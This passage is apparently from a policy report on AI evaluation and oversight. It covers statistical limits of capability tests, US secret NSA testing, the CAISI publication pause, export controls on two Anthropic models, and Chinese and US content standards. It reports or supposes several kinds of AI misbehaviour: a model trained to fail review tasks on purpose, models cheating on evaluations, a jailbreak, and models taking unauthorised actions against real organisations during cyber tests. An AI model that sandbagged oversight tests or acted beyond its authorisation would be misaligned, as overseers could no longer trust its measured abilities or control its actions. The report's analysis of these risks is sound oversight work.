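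The main outcome was the share of people who completed the whole procedure. This was 5.2% (4 of 77) in the group with language models and 6.6% (5 of 76) in the other group, a difference well within what chance would produce (*p* = 0.76). From these counts, the approximate 95% range for the effect of language models runs from cutting the success rate by nearly four-fifths to almost tripling it.

The trial was too small to exclude a large effect on this measure. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. They therefore also pooled the individual tasks in an unplanned analysis, in which language models appeared to raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically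 significant on its own.

The written tests and the laboratory trial may both be right. A novice can find the correct instruction with a model's help and still contaminate a sample, which written tests don't measure. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Its estimate is also too uncertain to prove that AI gives novices no help, while the written tests alone can't establish that knowledge carries over to laboratory work. Until there is a larger trial with current models, an agency can take precautions without ruling on which kind of test is correct.

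### What stays the same when the method changes

METR (2026) warned in January that it could not tell whether one model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but noted that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise. When two models take the same test, an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores, so their errors tend to be correlated. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 14 points when the errors are independent and about 6 when their correlation is 0.8.

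The ARC-AGI-3 results also give a stable ranking. Astra beat Sol by 62.7% to 7.8% with the Standard harness, and by 99.9% to 38.3% when each had a better memory. The second comparison is rougher because OpenAI tested Sol on the public puzzles, while ARC Prize tested Astra on hidden ones. Rankings deserve less trust when the scores are close, and METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous leader.

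METR also considers the long-term trend in time horizons more reliable than any single value. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so an error of a factor of two in the latest value changes the count by only one. A government can be fairly confident that models' ability to do software work has grown quickly, even if it can't say exactly how capable the latest model is.

Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks, give another kind of stable result. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On a 32-step range, with the same limit on how much text each model could process, each generation did better than the one before, and the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

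When the institute raised the limit tenfold, though, performance improved by as much as 59% and showed no sign of levelling off. The ranges also had no human defenders. An official could therefore rule that a model can complete certain steps in a stated environment, but not that it would stop there under a higher limit, or that it would succeed against a defended company.

### A scientific conference as referee

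Somebody has to judge which findings are this stable, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024. The paper gives two examples of questions the conference could take up: which evaluations measure what they are supposed to measure, and which thresholds should bring a developer under a rule. Laws already rely on such judgements. For example, the EU's AI Act calls for tests that reflect the "state of the art".

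Bommasani suggests starting with cheap trials, such as a standing working group, a dedicated track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after the conference. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors try to reach agreement through discussion rather than votes. Where they can't, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms and record dissent. This would be useful for AI evaluation, because a regulator would learn more from a statement such as "most specialists trust this test for ranking models but not for clearing them" than from an endorsement.

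Some AI researchers will object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and others that the field disagrees too much. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy, that climate scientists also disagreed widely at first, and that people who disagree about AI's dangers can still agree on better measurement. He acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry money, but thinks it can manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers. Such conflicts may be harder to manage when a decision affects every large sponsor at once.

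Critics of the IPCC say that its search for agreement favours moderate forecasts and plays down extreme ones. A conference on AI evaluation might have the same problem, since AI experts, as Bommasani notes, disagree most about extreme risks. The IPCC also takes about five years over each full report, whereas OpenAI recommended and abandoned SWE-bench Pro within one year. A conference would therefore need to review its statements at every meeting and quickly withdraw any that no longer hold.

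Bommasani warns that several parallel attempts to form a consensus could fragment the field. This is a fair concern about official statements, since a regulator needs to know which one to use. But it would be a poor reason to discourage rival tests, because people found the faults in the coding benchmarks only by continuing to check tests that others had accepted.

### Questions that could bear a ruling now

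The evidence supports different degrees of official standing for different questions.

| Question | Could an official body rule on it now? |
|---|---|
| Has this model completed a given task under stated conditions? | Yes, if others can inspect the record |
| Is one model clearly more capable than another at this kind of task? | Yes, when both use the same harness and the gap is large |
| Is a model's ability below a fixed line? | Only provisionally, with a stated method and an expiry date |
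| Will a model behave in use as it does in tests? | No |
| How much do current models help novices in a laboratory? | No |

Governments can be much firmer about what developers must report than about whether a model is dangerous. A government could already require developers to state the harness, the computing budget, the number of runs and the treatment of cheating, and to report the results under each reasonable scoring rule. Sol's developer would then report its result as "11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours". A regulator who had set a threshold of 40 hours would see that whether Sol fell above or below it depended only on the scoring rule, and could order more tests or hold the model back for a month while evaluators studied the attempts in which it cheated.

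## Who tests AI models in the United States and who may publish the results

Two parts of the US government test advanced AI models: the NSA, under Executive Order 14409, and a small testing unit in the Commerce Department. The Commerce unit was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026 and is now called CAISSI. The administration has not published the NSA's test or the rules for taking part in it, and the Commerce unit stopped publishing its assessments soon after the order.

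### What the June order provides

In section 3 of the order, the White House assigned the job of building the test to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They must consult several others, including NIST, CAISI's parent institute, but the text doesn't mention CAISI itself. Their "classified benchmarking process" measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities and determines the threshold above which it becomes a covered frontier model.

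The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the president's cyber and science advisers and the head of CISA. The phrase could refer to the threshold, the finding on each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as both.

The order is also vague about who may learn the results. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but nobody has a right to see them. Hickok points out that even a developer's staff may not learn how their model scored if they lack security clearance. Under the order, Congress gets no unclassified summary and its auditors have no role.

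Under the order, developers can voluntarily ask the government whether a model they are building counts as a covered frontier model, give officials access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. A trusted partner might be a power company that wants to find and repair weaknesses in its systems before attackers can use the model. The government's access lasts up to 30 days, though a developer could offer only ten. That access ends when the partners' access begins, so the public release may come later still. The order doesn't set a deadline for the government's verdict or a penalty if the verdict is bad.

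The order's clause ruling out mandatory licensing applies only to section 3. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing laws. The administration used one of those powers in the same month to take two Anthropic models off the market. The order creates no right that a developer or researcher could enforce in court.

The NSA's test is the only one accepted for designating a covered frontier model, but it is voluntary, so it prevents test shopping only among developers who participate. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to participate, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

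### The August framework

On 3 August, a White House official told reporters that the rules for voluntary testing were complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the rules with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Only participating companies would receive the details, according to three unnamed sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the contents also comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

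Sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

This reported definition does not match the order, under which a model's cyber capability determines whether it qualifies for review. Suppose two models each score 80 on a test with a threshold of 70. One is closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on its own computers. The other is open, so anyone can download its weights. Under the reported definition, only the closed model qualifies for review, even though users can cheaply remove the open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

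The framework excludes open models for a practical reason. Some of the strongest come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Officials told industry that they might add open models later (Mitchell, 2026, in *SCOOP*).

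Nolan also reports that developers should submit models close to their finished form, and that a mixed group of officials would run the reviews. Testing a finished model gives a better idea of what the public will receive, but by then the company's own staff and software may have used it for months. She notes that an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its employees' access.

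Makers of small and open models worry instead that they could lose business without having failed any test, if the framework leaves them out and customers start asking for "government-approved" models. Companies would then find the scheme hard to avoid, even though it is legally voluntary.

By September, people in the industry were still unsure how to approach the government, who would review their models and which models the government meant. One of them summed up the official definition as "you know what I mean" in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which reported that the framework lacked rules for publicly reporting incidents.

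### Which parts of the test need to be secret

A realistic cyber test may contain software flaws that nobody has repaired yet, and publishing the tasks would reveal those flaws to attackers. It would also make it easier for a developer to avoid review by training its model to do worse on the test. Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 tasks and the threshold for review is 60. A developer that knows the tasks can train the model to fail 20 of those 70. The model then scores 50 and avoids review, but it may still be as capable as before when an attacker gives it slightly different tasks.

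There are also arguments for central control. Intelligence agencies know about attacks that civilian testers may never have seen, and a developer would rather deal with one process than with separate demands from several agencies. According to the Singapore broadcaster CNA, a White House official told the news site The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leadership needed to be closer to the White House. But the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

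In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) accepts that the government should classify information that would help someone carry out an attack. But he objects to hiding the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging such models.

| Information | Who can see it | Main risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | People with clearance | Attackers learn methods and developers train for the test |
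| Threshold | Not published | A developer who can predict its score may aim just below |
| Definition of a covered model | Participating companies | Little |
| Result for each model | Developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Attackers learn which models are most useful |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Not published | Little |

Secrecy about the threshold is easier to defend than secrecy about the definition, but it would prevent outsiders from discovering inconsistent decisions, such as clearing a model that scored 62 and designating one that scored 58. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing how many models they had tested and how many had crossed the threshold, and by releasing old thresholds once newer models had made them irrelevant.

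A secret evaluation can help defenders even if it gives the public no reason to trust a model. Londoño considers secret evaluations self-defeating because their purpose is to give the public a second opinion on the developer's safety claims, but the order also aims to give defenders early access to dangerous models. A power company, for example, can repair its systems even if the public never hears about the test.

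### Outside assessors and assigned auditors

Secrecy also makes outside review of the NSA's work more important. The Federation of American Scientists names federally funded research centres for this role, including the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two centres run by the non-profits MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres already have secure buildings and staff who know the field. Federal agencies with the necessary clearance would still make the final decision.

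Rechecking even a few models could reveal frequent mistakes. If the NSA had been wrong about one in five of the models it cleared as below its threshold, an assessor who accurately rechecked ten of them at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake. The federation admits that an extra assessor takes time and money, but expects this to be manageable because these centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

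Those contracts are also a weakness of the proposal. The centres take no money from AI developers, but they depend on the department that contains the NSA. They could probably correct technical errors, since that threatens nobody's budget. They would find it harder to contradict the NSA director if he or she had strong reasons to want a particular answer.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and without published criteria, a company that officials reject cannot tell whether it was unqualified or out of favour.

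The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private safety auditors, fund them through fees from developers, and assign an auditor to each job. Developers now either test their own models or choose the company that does. The federation prefers private auditors under federal oversight partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics.

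Assignment matters more than it may seem. Suppose there are five accredited auditors. Four of them pass 20% of dangerous models and the fifth passes 60%. If developers can choose, those with dangerous models go to the fifth, and 60% of the models pass. If the clearinghouse assigns auditors at random, the average is

(4 × 20% + 60%) ÷ 5 = 28%

and a lenient auditor gains no business by being lenient. The Senate supported a similar idea for credit ratings in 2010, but it never took effect.

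But the proposed fee is voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could refuse to join. Buyers and insurers might eventually insist on an audit from the clearinghouse, but otherwise Congress would have to require one. Congress would then be limiting developers to the clearinghouse's auditors without prescribing how they test. That seems to suit a young science better than an official test would, provided the clearinghouse accredits auditors who use different methods.

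### How CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it early in Trump's second term. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, so publication depended on officials' willingness.

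In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The removal is well documented, but the explanation is less certain because it comes from anonymous officials.

On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release (*Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Officials described the agreements as renegotiated versions of Biden-era ones (*U.S. to assess new AI models before their release*, Aruba Today). Later that month, the Commerce Department deleted the announcement from its website without explanation. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had told CAISI to remove it (*White House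 Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried by Hindustan Times). The deletion did not itself cancel the agreements, and nobody has reported that the testing stopped.

The same newspaper report is the main source on how CAISI stopped publishing. In June, about a week after Trump signed the executive order, people familiar with the matter said that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said many agencies were contributing, but did not address the claim directly. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

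Several outlets have since repeated the story, but that doesn't necessarily make it more certain, because they may be relying on the same few officials. It is easier to confirm that publication stopped. According to ABC News, members of Congress asked about the missing reports in August, and the assessments had not resumed by 8 November. The June instruction was apparently temporary, so the more important question may be why the pause has lasted so long.

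Burns's successor also resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. CAISI became CAISSI in the autumn, around the time Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" for AI. On 12 October, CNA relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither report names its sources.

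Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the administration or the industry. Others think closer contact with the president's staff could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but influence over private decisions would not help outside researchers check a test.

Much of the centre's work has continued. Two unnamed sources told Transformer that it was still testing advanced models and doing research after the instruction in June, and NIST still lists testing and evaluation among its main AI activities. The centre's budget is somewhat larger than the usual figure of $10 million, because a $10 million government loan adds about $5 million in each of two years. Scale AI published the DualChem questions with the centre in October, so the centre's name can still appear on public work. But DualChem is a private company's benchmark,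 whereas the missing reports were the government's own assessments of particular models.

Some members of Congress want to give the centre a firmer legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would write its existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is a more ambitious draft. Transformer reports that it would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and let it license private auditors. The largest developers would have to use a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The choice of test could stay open.

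The draft has little chance in the current Congress because most Democrats object to how far it would override state AI laws. If it passed, legal duties would make the centre harder to abolish, but officials could still keep its results private unless one of those duties was to publish them.

### The controls on Mythos and Fable

The administration took its most forceful action against an AI model without relying on the NSA's test. In June 2026, when Anthropic decided to give more people access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, the Commerce Department placed the models under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic said it could not enforce the rule in practice, so it shut the models down for everyone.

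The published evidence for this decision is thin. The libertarian Cato Institute, which opposes the controls, says the government relied on verbal evidence and that nobody has reported an expert-led evaluation behind the decision. The concern began when a private company or organisation claimed to have found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials beforehand and that they had assured the company that the model was safe. If that is accurate, either the jailbreak was new information or officials disagreed about the same information.

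CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer concludes that these tests had little influence and attributes the decision to a struggle among the president's advisers. Anthropic's report on the models lists several weaknesses that the British AI Security Institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI's tests may have been less productive, or Anthropic may have been unable to publish the results.

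Access returned after weeks of private talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access to the models, according to Transformer. Fable came back with stricter safeguards, which limit what it will do and send more requests to weaker models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) presents the episode as one of several informal reviews that summer. The government also worked with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said it had given officials early access to a cyber model.

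An outsider cannot tell from this sequence whether the government caught a real danger, overreacted to a false alarm, or used a real but minor problem as leverage. Published test results from before and after the repair would have helped. Suppose testers had tried the reported jailbreak 200 times on each version of Fable, and it had worked 120 times on the old version and three times on the new one. Those counts would have been good evidence of a serious weakness and an effective repair, and officials could have released them without revealing the jailbreak. If the jailbreak had worked only five times on the old version and three on the new, the case for the controls would have looked much weaker.

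The government may still have been right to act before it had such numbers, since even a modest chance of danger can justify a short pause. But this pause lasted weeks, long enough to run the test. It kept customers around the world from using the models and independent researchers from examining them.

The controls are hard to place among the five degrees because the degrees rank methods. The Commerce Department acted on a safety claim about two models without making any test official or publishing a method that anyone could challenge. The Cato Institute calls the result a licensing system in disguise, because a developer that refuses a voluntary review may expect retaliation. One episode does not prove that refusing would bring retaliation, particularly as Anthropic says it had cooperated. But it gives other developers a reason not to risk refusing, which makes the voluntary test closer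 to a required one.

Britain, by contrast, made an embarrassing result public. Nolan reports that the AI Security Institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions that models took against real people and organisations during its cyber evaluations in July, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. Its disclosure let other testers learn about a danger in the testing procedure, and the institute began building new controls to prevent a repeat.

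### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). Its four layers are controls within the company, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Duball interprets the accord as a decision to keep relying on self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). But the accord leaves room for later federal legislation (Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026)).

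The independent auditors are supposed to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A system can work as intended and still be dangerous. For example, a model meant to answer every chemistry question would work as intended even if its answers could help someone make a poison. The signatories also promised to work to prevent their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, which is closer to a test of harm.

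In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI work. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Developers know their models better than anyone else, and such a body could update its standards faster than Congress can change a law, but the companies would be writing the tests they have to pass.

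Clayton's task force met the signatories on 3 December and announced the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date.

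The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could use that month to study a company's systems, but the company could also use it to help write standards that suit the auditor's methods. The signatories plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and have stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). They have apparently not set a date for the internal-control standards.

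Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is still worth asking. The accord does not create a clearinghouse, so companies can pick a lenient auditor, as bond sellers picked lenient rating agencies. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

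The accord recognises external audits but does not legally require them, since the government cannot punish a company that skips one. If all six companies keep their promises, audits will become required in practice, at least for them, but no particular method will. This leaves room for rival tests, but also for companies to pick the tests they expect to pass. Publishing the audit reports would let outsiders compare the auditors and notice if one never found a problem, but none of the December deadlines concerns publication.

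## Official definitions of safe, truthful and neutral AI output

Software can check whether an AI model has captured the flag in a cyber test. It is much harder to check whether an answer about a war or an election is truthful or neutral, because someone first has to decide what a good answer is. China and the United States have both written such decisions into their rules for language models, but under very different legal systems. A Chinese company must assess the safety of any chatbot that could influence public opinion, and register it with the authorities. The American rules cover only models that federal agencies buy, and a developer can refuse to sell to the government, criticise the rules or challenge them in court.

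### China's list of 31 risks

In February 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), which tells companies how to test a model before registering it. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says it sets the standard for the security assessment in China's 2023 rules on generative AI. A national standard based on it, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps its 31 risks and main pass marks. The drafters included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, as well as Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose own models have to pass the test.

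| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, spreading false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
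| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's physical or mental health, defamation | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly contradicting common scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception" | 20 |

Each provider writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it monthly. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and people check the model's answers. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The provider repeats the test with the same pass mark, using software that looks for keywords or classifies the answers. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, and the provider updates it weekly.

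A single 90% pass mark covers political content as well as physical and criminal harm. Suppose two models each score 92% on 1,000 questions. One model's 80 failures harm the national image, and the other's encourage people to injure themselves. Both models pass with the same score, although most parents would care which one their child was using.

The minimum numbers of questions make this worse. They add up to 1,130 of the bank's 2,000 questions, so the provider decides how to distribute the other 870. If it includes only the required 20 questions about endangering someone's health, they make up 1% of the bank. A model that gave a dangerous answer to all 20 and passed everything else would score about 99%. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, and providers already have to sort their questions by risk.

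The 2024 document also tells providers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons. None of these appears by name among the 31 risks. An evaluator could count a recipe for poison as endangering health or as content prohibited by law, but a question bank could meet every minimum without asking about poison. The difference from Western usage is partly linguistic, since the Chinese word *ānquán* means both safety and security.

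A model that refused every question would probably do well on the main test, so the standard also tests refusals. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and samples at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. This is a sensible safeguard that many Western safety tests lack.

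The questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a developer can't pass by training the model to refuse every question about Chinese politics. The model has to answer most such questions without harming the national image, and the easiest way to do that is probably to repeat the official account.

### What 900 passes out of 1,000 show

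If a model passes exactly 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions, the 95% range for its true pass rate on questions like those in the bank is

90% ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) = 88.1% to 91.9%

A model just below the threshold can therefore pass by luck. If its true rate is 89%, it gets at least 900 right in about 17% of samples. TC260-003 doesn't limit how many samples a provider may draw. With ten fresh samples from a large bank, this model would have about an 84% chance of passing at least once, and the provider could report the passing result.

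The range also doesn't account for questions that the provider left out of the bank. Suppose 30% of users' questions resemble those in the bank, and the model gives acceptable answers to 90% of these but only 50% of the rest. Its pass rate in use is then 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50%, or 62%. A larger sample from the same bank would estimate the 90% more precisely, but it wouldn't show that the pass rate in use is 62%.

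The 2024 document lets the provider carry out the assessment itself or hire another company to do it. An in-house report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person responsible for its legal part, though the legal representative may sign in two of these roles. The provider submits the report when it registers the service. Officials don't have to rely on the provider's results. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that staff from China's internet regulator were putting their own questions to companies' models.

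On paper, the standard allows some flexibility despite its numerical thresholds. GB/T marks a recommended standard, and the 2025 version presents its list of risks and its test methods as reference material, though the 90% pass mark is in the main text. TC260-003 allowed providers to use different safety measures if they could prove that these worked equally well. But a company that needs the authorities' cooperation has little reason to try an unfamiliar method, so the official test may be hard to avoid in practice. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that officials can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

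*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), by the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, compared Chinese and American models' answers to 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused much more often, and the answers they did give tended to be shorter and less accurate. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the standard, because Chinese developers also train their models on text from a censored internet and have to obey older censorship laws.

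The American government has also measured political content. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Users of DeepSeek may well want to know this, but the evaluators had to decide which statements counted as misleading, which is much easier for a claim about a date than for one about who is to blame for a conflict.

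### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and indicates uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means developers don't deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

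The administration argues that earlier work on AI safety and fairness was itself political. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the Biden administration's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". The order gives better evidence, citing an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings, as Google's Gemini did in February 2024. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, which made sense for a request like "a nurse" but not for a request about a particular historical group. The company apologised and paused the feature. A private company had chosen which bias to correct, and its attempt had made the model less accurate.

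Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, support part of this argument, although they criticize the administration. They point out that evaluations of "fairness" or "safety" look like neutral measurements but rest on contested choices, and that the companies selling AI design many of them. Calling these evaluations "standards" suggests that experts have deliberated and agreed when they may not have. The same criticism applies to tests of ideological neutrality.

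The budget office put the order into practice on 11 December 2025 with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It told agencies to write the two principles into new contracts for language models, and to change existing contracts where practicable. Agencies must ask the vendor for its acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model, guides for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They can also ask about training, content filters, tests of political bias and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

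The guidance doesn't set a pass mark or name an official test. It also exempts the methods that agencies develop for testing AI in general, so CAISI doesn't have to apply the two principles when it designs a cyber test. Vendors must agree to the principles to win a contract, but they can choose how to measure whether their models comply.

### Measuring neutrality

The guidance mentions one method, testing pairs of prompts on political topics. An evaluator might ask a model for speeches for and against a tax cut, then compare how often it refuses each side and how good the speeches are. Suppose the model refuses 10 of 200 left-wing requests and 20 of 200 right-wing ones. The gap is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about zero to 10 points, so the vendor could plausibly attribute it to chance. With the same refusal rates and 1,000 pairs, the interval would be 2.7 to 7.3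 points, and the gap would be much harder to attribute to chance. The guidance doesn't specify the number of pairs or the largest acceptable gap.

Collecting more data doesn't help if the paired requests are badly matched. For example, a request for an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism isn't equivalent to a request for one arguing that they don't, because the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side. A model loses some truthfulness if it treats both requests alike, but looks biased if it treats them differently. Whoever selects the pairs can therefore influence the result, even if the scoring is fair.

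Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, approves of the order's aims but objects that language models reproduce patterns in text and have no mechanism for establishing facts. Evaluators can still measure truthfulness by comparing a model's answers with facts that all sides accept, such as dates and official statistics, and counting the errors. But a test limited to agreed facts would leave out most of the disputes that prompted the order.

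Her objections about enforcement are harder to answer. Vendors can evaluate their own models, and users' complaints usually go to the vendor rather than to the government. Most of the leading developers already had federal contracts when the guidance came out. Her organisation and others warned the budget office that xAI's Grok had repeated conspiracy theories about "white genocide" in South Africa and questioned the Holocaust's death toll, but agencies expanded their use of it. This shows why a vendor might doubt that officials will apply the principles equally, but it doesn't prove favouritism, because outsiders can't see how the government's version of Grok behaves.

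In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, proposed a contract clause that would let the government test AI systems itself. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the draft covers bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors the government chooses. Government testing would answer Hickok's objection to self-evaluation. But the GSA didn't reply when FedScoop asked what the scoring guide would look like or whether the agency would publish the results.

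Without a published guide, it is hard to tell what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Suppose an official asks a model why a coastal road keeps flooding, and the model mentions sea-level rise. One grader might consider this a relevant cause, while another might consider it an unwanted lecture on climate change. If two graders score the same 100 answers and disagree about 20, a vendor could pass with one and fail with the other. The GSA could measure this disagreement before using the test and publish the figure without revealing the questions.

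A Chinese developer knows the pass mark and writes the test questions itself, while an American vendor under the GSA's draft clause would know neither the pass mark nor the questions. The American vendor would still be freer overall, because if it failed the test it would lose federal contracts but could keep its product on the market.

### Free speech and the government as a customer

The government has a reasonable claim to decide what it buys. If an agency wants a model that summarises evidence without political commentary, it doesn't violate anybody's rights by choosing one. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

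The constitutional problem arises if contract terms change what a developer offers everyone else. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require American groups to adopt an official position against prostitution in order to receive money to fight HIV. The government could control how the groups used its money, but not what they said outside the programme. Because training a large model is expensive, a developer might train one model to satisfy the government and sell it to the public too.

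The budget office's guidance reduces this problem by letting agencies consider additional instructions and filters, which a vendor can apply to the government's version alone. A vendor would have a stronger First Amendment case if officials punished it for how its public chatbot answered, or used a vague test to exclude it because they disliked its views. The vendor could prove such a motive more easily if the government published its scoring guide and results, since the vendor could then show that a competitor had failed the same questions and kept its contract.

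### NIST's risk framework

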